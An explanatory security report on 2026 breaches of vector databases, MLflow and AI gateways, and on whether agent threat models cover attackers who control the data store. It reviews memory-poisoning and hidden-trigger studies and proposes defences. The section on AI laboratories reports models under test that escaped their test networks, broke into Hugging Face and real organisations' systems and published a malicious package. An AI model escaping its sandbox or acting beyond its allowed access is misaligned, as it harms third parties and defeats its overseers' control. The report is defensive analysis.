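### Managed and customer-hosted databases

How far a breach at the vendor can reach depends on where the database runs. Qdrant sells three arrangements:

| | Managed Cloud | Hybrid Cloud | Private Cloud |
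|---|---|---|---|
| Location of data, API keys, backups and database logs | Qdrant's infrastructure | Customer's infrastructure | Customer's infrastructure |
| Connection to Qdrant's console | Yes | Yes | None |
| What Qdrant can see | Performance figures and cluster names | Performance figures and cluster names | Nothing |
| Who secures the machines | Qdrant | Customer | Customer |

Qdrant promises that it "does not access" data stored in its managed service. For its other two offerings, its security documentation states that it has no access to the data. An intruder with Qdrant's administrative credentials would be restricted by that technical limit, but not by Qdrant's promise about its own conduct.

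Qdrant encrypts the storage volumes of its managed clusters, which protects the data if somebody removes or copies a disk without the key. But a running database has to decrypt its data to search it, so an intruder who controls the running system may still be able to read the data. Premium customers can supply their own keys, but the running cluster still has to use them.

Hybrid Cloud would have kept the data out of the infrastructure that the intruders entered, but it still depends on Qdrant for program images. The disruption on December 3 stopped hybrid customers from downloading those images, and someone who could replace them might get code into customers' own networks. No report suggests that anyone has done so. Qdrant signs its images, so a customer who checks the signatures should notice a replacement, unless the intruder also obtained the means to sign. As of December 6, the company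 had not specified how far the breach affected each arrangement.

Hosting a database oneself still isn't safer for everybody. The open databases that Orca found had no login because their operators had never set one up, which a managed service does for them. For the kitchen shop's software firm, the choice depends on whether its own staff would run and monitor the servers better than Qdrant does, and a small firm's staff often wouldn't. If the firm keeps medical or financial records and already employs people who secure its servers, the hybrid arrangement looks better, because a break-in at the vendor then doesn't automatically give the attacker access to the records.

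### Credentials stolen through MLflow

When a registered model changes, MLflow can notify other programs by sending a message to a web address. Its server let anyone who could reach it manage these notifications without logging in. An attacker could use them to make the server send a request to an internal address that outsiders can't reach, and then read the reply, which is called server-side request forgery. In a cloud, one such address belongs to the metadata service, which hands out the credentials that a machine uses to reach storage and other services.

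SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* reports that the security firm watchTowr observed attackers using CVE-2026-64849, a flaw in MLflow, to steal cloud credentials and other secrets. MLflow 3.10.0 had added a protection against requests that exploit the flaw, but attackers could bypass it. Version 3.15.0 fixes the flaw, which affects all earlier versions. CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on August 19, 2026 and urged federal agencies to patch it within two weeks.

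watchTowr said attacks began within hours of "CVE assignment", which could refer to either of two dates. MITRE's *MLflow* (2026) shows that the CVE number was reserved on July 20 and the description published on August 17. watchTowr probably meant August 17, because outsiders usually learn of a flaw when its description appears. Operators who search their old logs from July 20 would cover both dates with little extra work.

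The case is at the top of the scale based on watchTowr's report, although the firm named no victim and gave no count. The flaw's severity score of 9.3 reflects a high risk to confidentiality and a low risk to integrity, but it covers only what an attacker can do through the flaw itself. If the stolen credentials also allow writing to the storage where a company keeps its model files, the thief could replace a model. Upgrading MLflow would not prevent this, because the credentials would still work.

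### What attackers took from AI gateways

Attackers have broken into several AI gateways, and investigators have published what the attackers did, so gateways offer a comparison for vector databases. A gateway passes requests from a company's applications to one or more model providers and holds the providers' keys. Microsoft (2026) described break-ins at a gateway running LiteLLM, a workflow system called Kestra, and RAGFlow, which processes documents and supplies them to language models. RAGFlow is the most similar of the three to a vector database.

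The attackers copied provider keys from the LiteLLM gateway's PostgreSQL database and used the machine to mine cryptocurrency. In the RAGFlow case, they altered the program to send them any provider key an administrator entered later. Microsoft could not determine which flaw had let them run code there. It does not describe anyone copying a document collection or changing search results in any of the three cases. The attackers wanted computing power and keys they could use or sell.

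Attackers chose similar targets among decoys. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes honeypots that imitated Chroma, LiteLLM, LangChain and other AI software. The attacks it reports in detail hit gateways and agent frameworks, not Chroma. Some attackers installed mining software on the decoys, but this counts as an attempt on the scale because no real organisation lost anything.

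Attackers may also want the documents, but victims are less likely to notice when someone copies an index or changes one passage in it than when a cryptocurrency miner slows a machine or a stolen key runs up a bill.

### Have attackers used the Milvus, Chroma or Feast flaws?

No public source confirms an attack through any of them.

The official advisory for CVE-2026-26190, the Milvus flaw that left port 9091 open, includes demonstration code. CISA assessed the flaw in February 2026 and recorded a proof of concept but no active exploitation, according to GCVE. Wiz also reports no evidence of attacks. INCIBE's entry for CVE-2026-69111, a later shutdown flaw on the same port, gives no sign of exploitation.

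HOL, which tracks vulnerabilities in AI tools, checked the official record of the Chroma flaw (CVE-2026-45829) on November 5 and still found no report of exploitation.

Red Hat tested the Feast registry flaw, CVE-2026-56121, and ran code on Feast 0.62.0. According to its advisory, default installations of OpenShift AI are safe because they don't start the registry server. The security firm OffSeq has recorded no attack traffic against the flaw on its sensors, but warns that "a missing step is not evidence of safety."

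That warning applies to all three products. An attack on Chroma looks like a failed request, for example, so its victims might have nothing to report. Still, the MLflow attacks came to light within days. If criminals had been attacking Milvus or Chroma servers on a similar scale, a firm that runs decoys would probably have noticed.

Attacks on ordinary databases show what can happen to vector databases if criminals target them. ThaiCERT's *Publicly Exposed MongoDB Databases at Risk of Data Deletion and Ransom Extortion* (2026) reports that the security firm Flare found about 3,100 unprotected MongoDB servers. On nearly half of them, attackers had already deleted the data and demanded a ransom, typically $500 to $600 in bitcoin. Nobody has published a comparable count for vector databases.

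| Case | Highest step by December 6, 2026 | Evidence from |
|---|---|---|
| MLflow CVE-2026-64849 | Data loss confirmed, no victim named | SecurityWeek |
| LiteLLM gateway | Data loss confirmed | Microsoft |
| Unprotected MongoDB servers | Data loss confirmed | ThaiCERT |
| Qdrant Cloud | Compromise confirmed | Antipov |
| RAGFlow and Kestra | Compromise confirmed | Microsoft |
| Malicious models on Hugging Face | Attack attempts observed | Zhao and colleagues |
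| Milvus CVE-2026-26190 | Demonstration published | GCVE |
| Chroma CVE-2026-45829 | Demonstration published | Orca Security |
| Feast CVE-2026-56121 | Demonstration published | vuln.today |
| PostgreSQL CVE-2026-116331 | Demonstration published | The Hacker News |
| Milvus CVE-2026-69111 | Flaw reported | INCIBE |

### Replacing credentials

After a break-in, Qdrant told its customers to replace their clusters' API keys, the secrets that programs use to log in. Qdrant stores these keys only as hashes, from which a thief can't easily recover the originals, but an intruder on the machine might have seen a key in use.

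Customers who replace a key can also give the new one less access. According to Qdrant, a key can manage and write to the whole cluster by default. A customer can make the new key read-only or restrict it to certain collections. Keys also expire after 90 days unless the customer chooses another period. Expiry helps with forgotten keys, but it would not have helped against intruders who were inside for only a week.

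Attackers may need only one overlooked credential. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes how attackers used an unrevoked master key to steal tokens for the code-hosting site GitHub. They then published a malicious package on PyPI that stole credentials from others.

A firm should also build a clean machine before replacing its credentials, and create the new ones there. If the software firm had entered new provider keys while running the altered copy of RAGFlow, the attackers would have received those as well. Restarting the program might not have helped, because the attackers had changed the files that load when it starts. At the LiteLLM gateway, the attackers had added their own login key to a service account, and changing the company's passwords would not have removed it.

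Some stored text contains credentials, such as the passwords Orca found in support tickets. NHIMG, a group that studies credentials used by programs, recommends removing secrets from documents before indexing them. After a breach, the firm has to search its collection for passwords and keys and tell customers to change any it finds.

### Backup or rebuild?

Replacing credentials keeps an intruder out from then on, but it doesn't show whether the data was changed beforehand. If a shop's agent retrieves the refund policy from a database, for example, anyone who had write access may have added a false rule, and the agent will keep retrieving it after the credentials are replaced.

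Qdrant asked customers to look for unexpected changes, which is hard without something to compare against. If, for example, a firm's documents produce 40,000 chunks but its database holds 40,012 entries, the firm needs to explain the 12 extra entries. But an attacker who deleted a genuine entry for every false one would leave the count at 40,000, so the firm also has to compare the entries' text, labels and vectors. This would be quicker if the firm had signed its vectors before the break-in.

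If the firm finds changes, or can't make the comparison, it can restore a backup or rebuild the index from the original documents.

| | Restoring a backup | Rebuilding from trusted documents |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm must know | When the intrusion began | Which documents are genuine |
| What it needs | A copy from before that date, out of the intruder's reach | The originals and the embedding model |
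| Speed | Usually fast | Slower, since every chunk needs a new embedding |
| What it loses | Everything added since the backup | Records with no original, such as agent memory |
| What may survive | False content older than the backup | False content in the documents themselves |

A backup is clean only if it was made before the intruder arrived. Suppose a firm makes a copy every night, keeps seven, and discovers the break-in on December 3, when its oldest copy is from November 26. About two of the copies are clean if the intruder arrived on November 28, but none are if the intruder arrived on November 25. Qdrant's public estimate of "late November" covers both dates. Qdrant also keeps the managed service's backups on its own infrastructure, so the same intruder may have been able to reach them. Storing a copy with a different provider, under different credentials, avoids that risk.

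Rebuilding replaces every vector and label, so it works no matter when someone altered them, provided the program that makes them is clean. For a refund policy of a few dozen pages, it takes minutes, and the shop's managers can read the pages first. It works less well for customers' tickets, which may contain false claims.

Most firms would do best to combine the two. The software firm could rebuild the policies and help pages at once so that the agent can work again. It could then restore tickets and memories from its oldest backup, and keep them out of refund decisions until an employee has reviewed them. Before deleting the compromised database, it should save an offline copy, because investigators may need it and comparing it with the rebuilt index will show what the intruder changed. If the comparison reveals a false refund rule, the firm still has to review the refunds the agent approved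 while the rule was in the database.

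## Whether agent threat models include compromised infrastructure

A firm is unlikely to prepare for an altered refund policy unless its threat model includes that possibility. A threat model describes what needs protecting, what an attacker can do and which parts of the system are assumed trustworthy. Researchers also write one for each defence they test, because a defence that works against a dishonest customer may be useless against someone who has broken into the database.

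Three questions help show whether a threat model covers compromised infrastructure: whether it allows the attacker to write directly to the store the agent reads, whether it allows them to run code on the machine that hosts the store, and what must stay trustworthy for the defence to work.

A study can rule out both kinds of access and still be good research, since an experiment on malicious emails doesn't have to cover stolen database passwords. But if a company combines several defences, they may all leave out the same attacker.

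### Defences that trust the store

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that helps hospital staff look up patients' records. The staff share the agent's memory, and the attacker is an ordinary user who tries to make the agent save a false link between two patients' ID numbers. The attacker can send many queries but can't read or write the memory directly.

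That restriction affects the results. On GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded 62% of the time when the memory was empty, but only about 7% when it already held six genuine records, two of them about the same patient. An intruder with write access to the database could delete the genuine records first. The researchers also propose giving each memory a trust score and ignoring those that score too low. If the database keeps the scores beside the memories, the same intruder could raise the score of a false one.

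*Trojan Hippo Bench* (Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tests an email assistant against an attacker who sends it an email with hidden instructions. The assistant saves these to its memory and follows them weeks later, when the user mentions something private such as their income. The attacker knows how the assistant works but can't change its code or access its memory directly. Das and colleagues exclude direct tampering as "less realistic".

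Das and colleagues assume that the attacker can't edit the agent's memory directly. This is reasonable for a personal email assistant, because anyone can send an email but few people can get into the provider's database. It is less safe for a firm that keeps many shops' policies with an outside supplier, as the Qdrant Cloud breach showed. The strictest defence they tested, a policy they describe as provably secure, stopped the attack in every configuration, but the result doesn't show whether it would stop an intruder who edits the memory.

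*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) presents a defence for agent memory that checks a memory's history as well as its signature. Whoever writes a memory signs it, and each new memory lists the earlier ones that influenced it. Before a sensitive action such as a payment, the system checks whether the memories behind it trace back to an untrusted source. Suppose the kitchen shop's agent summarises a customer's ticket and saves the summary. The summary has the agent's genuine signature, but its history leads back to the customer, so the system would refuse to issue a refund based on it.

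The history relies on an estimate, from 0 to 1, of how strongly one memory influenced the next. In one of Ouyang and Hou's tests, the estimate starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% at each step, so at the fifth step it is 0.9 × 0.7⁴ = 0.216. A system that ignored links weaker than 0.3 would lose track of the untrusted source at that step. Ouyang and Hou conclude that a system allowing five steps needs a threshold of 0.1 or lower.

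Ouyang and Hou assume that an attacker can add text only through routes the agent already permits. They also assume that searches return only entries that are in the store, that the signing keys stay secret and that nobody has tampered with the agent's host machine. Their model leaves out attackers who write directly to the database, but the signatures still give some protection against them because the added records would lack valid signatures. The signatures wouldn't help if a compromised search server withheld a genuine record, such as a refund policy. Someone running code on the agent's machine could steal the keys or turn off the signature check.

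### A survey of 116 papers

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts 116 papers into seven layers: the model, its reasoning, memory, tools, communication between agents, outside components such as packages, and governance. Chu argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack at another.

The formal version of this claim is narrower. It applies to a defence that reads data from only one layer, and to an attack whose harmful content stays entirely within a different layer. The defence then receives the same input whether or not there is an attack, so its chance of raising an alarm doesn't change:

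P(alarm, given an attack) = P(alarm, given no attack)

This follows from the conditions, but a working agent often doesn't meet them. A filter that scans customers' messages can't detect that someone has changed the refund policy in the database. But once the agent retrieves the policy, the text enters the model's prompt, where another filter can scan it. A payment system can also refuse a $500 refund without any information about the database. Chu accepts that defences which combine data from several layers can do better than the strict result allows.

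Chu's threat model includes three kinds of attacker: an outsider who can plant content but has no access to the system, a user with limited access, and someone who compromises an upstream component such as a model or tool. An intruder in a supplier's cloud database might count as the third kind, but someone who entered the kitchen shop's own database through an unprotected port doesn't fit any of them well.

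The survey can't show how often infrastructure is an agent's weak point. Apart from a couple of incident reports that Chu found through citations, the search left out vendor advisories, where flaws like those in Milvus and Feast usually appear. Chu also classified all the papers without a second reviewer, and warns that any count could be off by one. An error of that size matters more in a category with only six papers, such as attacks on memory that carry over from one session to the next, than in the total of 116.

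### Models that let the attacker further in

*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) draws on 198 papers to list eleven ways of attacking a system built on a language model. The list includes employees with access to the retrieval data, stolen credentials, malware on the company's network and known flaws in the operating system or web server. The software flaws it cites include CVE-2024-8309, the injection flaw in LangChain's graph chain.

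Their list covers both direct writes and code on the host, but not what a company can still trust after one of these attacks succeeds. Their severity ratings also leave out harm to the business because it varies between companies. They score retrieval database poisoning at 4.2 (medium) and rate the damage to integrity as low. A low integrity rating may suit an agent that only answers questions, but a high one is easier to defend for an agent that pays refunds. Changing that rating alone would raise the score to 5.9.

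Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, considers how separate weaknesses might combine. In the main scenario, a hidden rule lies dormant in many agents until a common signal makes them destroy data. The rule could enter through a poisoned memory or retrieval database, and attackers could also use model files and packages that run code when someone loads them. Lasting, large-scale damage requires six conditions at once:

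damage = rule planted ∧ rule survives ∧ trigger arrives ∧ agent has authority ∧ target is within reach ∧ recovery fails

The symbol ∧ means "and", so preventing any one condition is enough. Some conditions are much easier to prevent than others. Finding a hidden rule in a large memory means judging what each text might lead an agent to do, whereas ordinary program code can decide whether to allow a tool call. Matsuoka therefore favours controls that the agent can't change, such as a separate program that approves each action, logs in storage the agent can't reach, and protected backups.

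Matsuoka also describes a case similar to the kitchen shop's, in which an agent remembers a false approval and relies on it weeks later to make a payment. Experiments have shown that planted memories can change an agent's later actions, but Matsuoka had found no public report of a loss of this kind as of August 5, 2026. A simple permission check wouldn't prevent the payment, because the agent is allowed to make it. Matsuoka recommends checking authorization again whenever a retrieved memory leads to a serious action.

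| Threat model | Direct writes to the store? | Code on the host? | What must stay trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunil and colleagues | No | No | The memory store and the agent's software |
| Das and colleagues | No | No | The memory store, the agent's code and the user |
| Ouyang and Hou | No | No | The host, the signing keys, the model and the search |
| Chu | Only through a compromised component | Only through a compromised component | Differs by layer |
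| Moia and colleagues | Yes, by insiders and others | Yes | Not fixed, since the work catalogues threats |
| Matsuoka | Yes | Yes, through unsafe files and packages | Approval program, logs and backups outside the agent |

The three studies that test defences exclude direct writes from their threat models, while Matsuoka and Moia et al. include them but run no experiments on defences. These six works are not a representative sample, and some research does test attackers with database access. Li et al. inserted malicious vectors, and Wanger designed signatures to expose altered ones.

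### What security guidance specifies

Guidance can name a risk, such as "poisoned documents", without specifying an attacker or a control that an engineer can test. For example, the attacker could be "someone with a stolen database password who can edit any record", and a testable control could be "a search for one shop never returns another shop's documents".

OWASP (2026) published its current list of risks for language-model applications in August. Vector and embedding weaknesses are now entry LLM09, and Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* reports that their scope hasn't changed since 2025. Eric (2026) summarises the new entry in *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題*, a Chinese-language post on a Taiwanese technology site. Besides leaks, text recovery and poisoning, the summary lists jammed searches, attempts to find out whether the store holds a particular item, and poisoned caches. It still doesn't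 include code execution on the database server.

According to Eric, OWASP recommends that the server apply the tenant filter as part of the search instead of removing forbidden results afterwards. A company can test that, and Eric did so with three invented refund policies:

| Policy | Refund period | Similarity to the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's approved policy | 30 days | 0.716 | First only when no closer match is allowed |
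| Another company's policy | 365 days | 0.805 | First without the filter, removed by it |
| An unapproved policy under the company's own label | 180 days | 0.783 | First even with the filter |

The filter worked correctly, but the agent received a false policy. Eric used only a few documents and an in-memory version of Qdrant, so the test shows what the filter can and can't do but doesn't measure how often attacks succeed.

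OWASP's separate list for agentic applications, first published in December 2025, comes closer to covering infrastructure. It includes memory and context poisoning, supply chain weaknesses and unexpected code execution, although the code execution entry mainly concerns code that an agent writes or runs. OWASP (2026) has since announced an Agent Control Standard for securing agents.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* recommends restricting access to embeddings by role, checking permissions at retrieval, deleting outdated vectors and watching for suspicious probing. An engineer can readily test most of these, but monitoring is harder to test until someone decides which behaviour should raise an alarm. The Alliance also publishes MAESTRO, a framework for agent threat models whose seven layers include data operations and deployment infrastructure. These layers show a team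 where to look, but the team still has to work out what an intruder could do in its own system.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogues attackers' methods against AI systems, and NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Moia and colleagues judged in 2025 that both gave only limited coverage of attacks on the systems around a language model. That judgement is more than a year old, and MITRE and NIST revise their material.

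Broad categories can also hide differences in what a company needs to do. Chu compares a malicious email tool that secretly copied messages with a GitHub Copilot flaw that let project files run code. Both had the same OWASP label, but the first required checks on which tools a company installs, while the second required a sandbox around the tools' output.

In May 2025, CISA and other government agencies advised AI operators to track where their data comes from, sign it and keep it on trusted infrastructure. Firms can test signing and tracking, but the infrastructure advice is harder to apply because they need to know what happens if their trust is misplaced.

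### What AI laboratories disclose

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all keep memories between sessions, but outside research reveals little about the stores that hold them. Das and colleagues tested models from OpenAI and Google inside an assistant they built themselves, so their results don't show how either company protects its users' memories.

Laboratories have been more open about infrastructure failures during tests. Matsuoka summarises OpenAI's account of one such incident in July 2026. Models being tested for hacking ability exploited a previously unknown flaw in a package server, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, where they ran code in a system that processes datasets. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered any public model or dataset.

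Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which models had compromised real organisations' systems. In one incident, a model published a malicious package that ran on 15 real machines. These disclosures are useful for threat modelling, partly because they show that an intruder on a server may be an AI agent.

However, the failures they describe involve test networks, credentials and packages. Matsuoka's summary does not cover the databases that hold customers' documents or memories. A company that buys hosted memory should ask its provider who can write to the store, how it separates customers' data and whether the logs would show that a record had been altered. A laboratory might reasonably keep its network design secret from attackers, but it can answer these questions without revealing that design.

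### The case for widening agent threat models

The argument that agent threat models are incomplete has five premises:

1. Agents act on what their data systems return.
2. Intruders sometimes gain control of those systems.
3. Threat models for agents often leave such intruders out.
4. A defence tested without such an intruder may fail against one.
5. No other plan in the organisation covers what the agent would do next.

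If all five are true, a company that relies on these threat models has no plan for an agent that works normally but reads from a compromised store.

Agents clearly act on retrieved data, since companies connect them to it for that purpose. The breaches at Qdrant Cloud and the RAGFlow installation support the claim that intruders break into these systems, although nobody knows how often this happens. No public case shows an intruder changing a stored policy to make an agent pay out.

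The evidence that threat models leave out intruders is more limited. Sunil et al., Das et al. and Ouyang et al. explicitly exclude them, but Chu did not count how many of the 116 papers do the same. Moia et al. show that not all threat models leave them out.

A defence can still work when its assumptions are false. MemLineage's signatures would expose a record that an intruder inserted, even though Ouyang and Hou assume that intruders can't insert one. But a company can't use the success rates from these studies to predict what would happen after a break-in.

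That leaves the premise that nobody else has planned for the agent's behaviour, which many security engineers would reject.

### Does ordinary security already cover this?

Companies already have people who protect databases by installing updates, restricting network access, limiting each account's permissions, keeping logs and making backups. Nearly every flaw in Milvus, Qdrant, Feast and PostgreSQL calls for one of these measures, which are the same whether the database serves an agent or a website. On this view, researchers who study prompt injection are right to assume that the database is secure.

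A separate threat model could make matters worse, because the team that builds the agent may know little about databases, and each team might assume that the other has dealt with a problem. No defence works against an attacker who controls everything, so every threat model has to exclude some attacks.

We can test this reply on the kitchen shop's refund agent. Suppose its policy record lets it refund up to $50 without asking a manager, and an intruder with a stolen database password changes the limit to $500. If the shop receives 40 claims a day above $50, worth $120 on average, the agent now pays out up to 40 × $120 = $4,800 a day without a manager's review. Many of these claims will be honest, so $4,800 is the daily amount at risk, not the expected loss.

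Ordinary security measures have a good chance of preventing the change. The stolen password might not work from outside the company's network, or the account might be read-only. If those measures fail, very little looks wrong. The database accepts a valid login and a valid edit. The agent then retrieves the shop's own policy, the model follows it correctly, and the payment system receives a request from an account that is allowed to issue refunds.

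The database team may also have given the policy record little protection because the shop publishes its refund policy on its website, so a stranger reading the record would do no harm. Once the agent was connected, that public text began to control payments, and the database team may not know this unless the people who built the agent tell them.

How well a control works after the break-in depends on how far the intruder got:

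| Control | Intruder can edit the policy record | Intruder can run code on the database server | Intruder can run code on the agent's machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter by shop | No protection | No protection | No protection |
| Signature on the policy, checked by the agent | Reveals the edit | Reveals an edit, but not every missing record | Intruder can skip the check |
| Refund limit in the agent's program | Limits each refund | Limits each refund | Intruder can remove the limit |
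| Refund limit in the payment system | Limits each refund | Limits each refund | Still limits each refund |

Even if an intruder can't get the signing key, the agent has to check the policy's version, or the intruder could restore an old, more generous policy that has a valid signature. The payment system's limit works only if the agent's account can't change it. The system also needs a daily limit, because an intruder could otherwise make many small refunds.

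The reply is right that agents don't need a new kind of security, since database engineers could have suggested all of these controls. But protecting the database isn't enough. Someone still has to identify the records that control an agent's actions and decide what the agent should do when one of them may be false. A careful infrastructure team might already do this, but patching schedules and firewall rules don't require it.

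A single threat model that both teams maintain would avoid the risk of each leaving the problem to the other. In the kitchen shop's model, the teams could assume that an intruder can edit any record in the database or run code on the database server, but doesn't control the payment system. The shop would then know it needs a separate plan for a break-in at the payment system.

The teams can test that threat model on a copy of the system that uses simulated payments. An engineer changes the refund limit directly in the database, asks the agent for a $300 refund, then deletes the policy and asks again. The system passes if both requests go to a manager and somebody receives an alert about the database.
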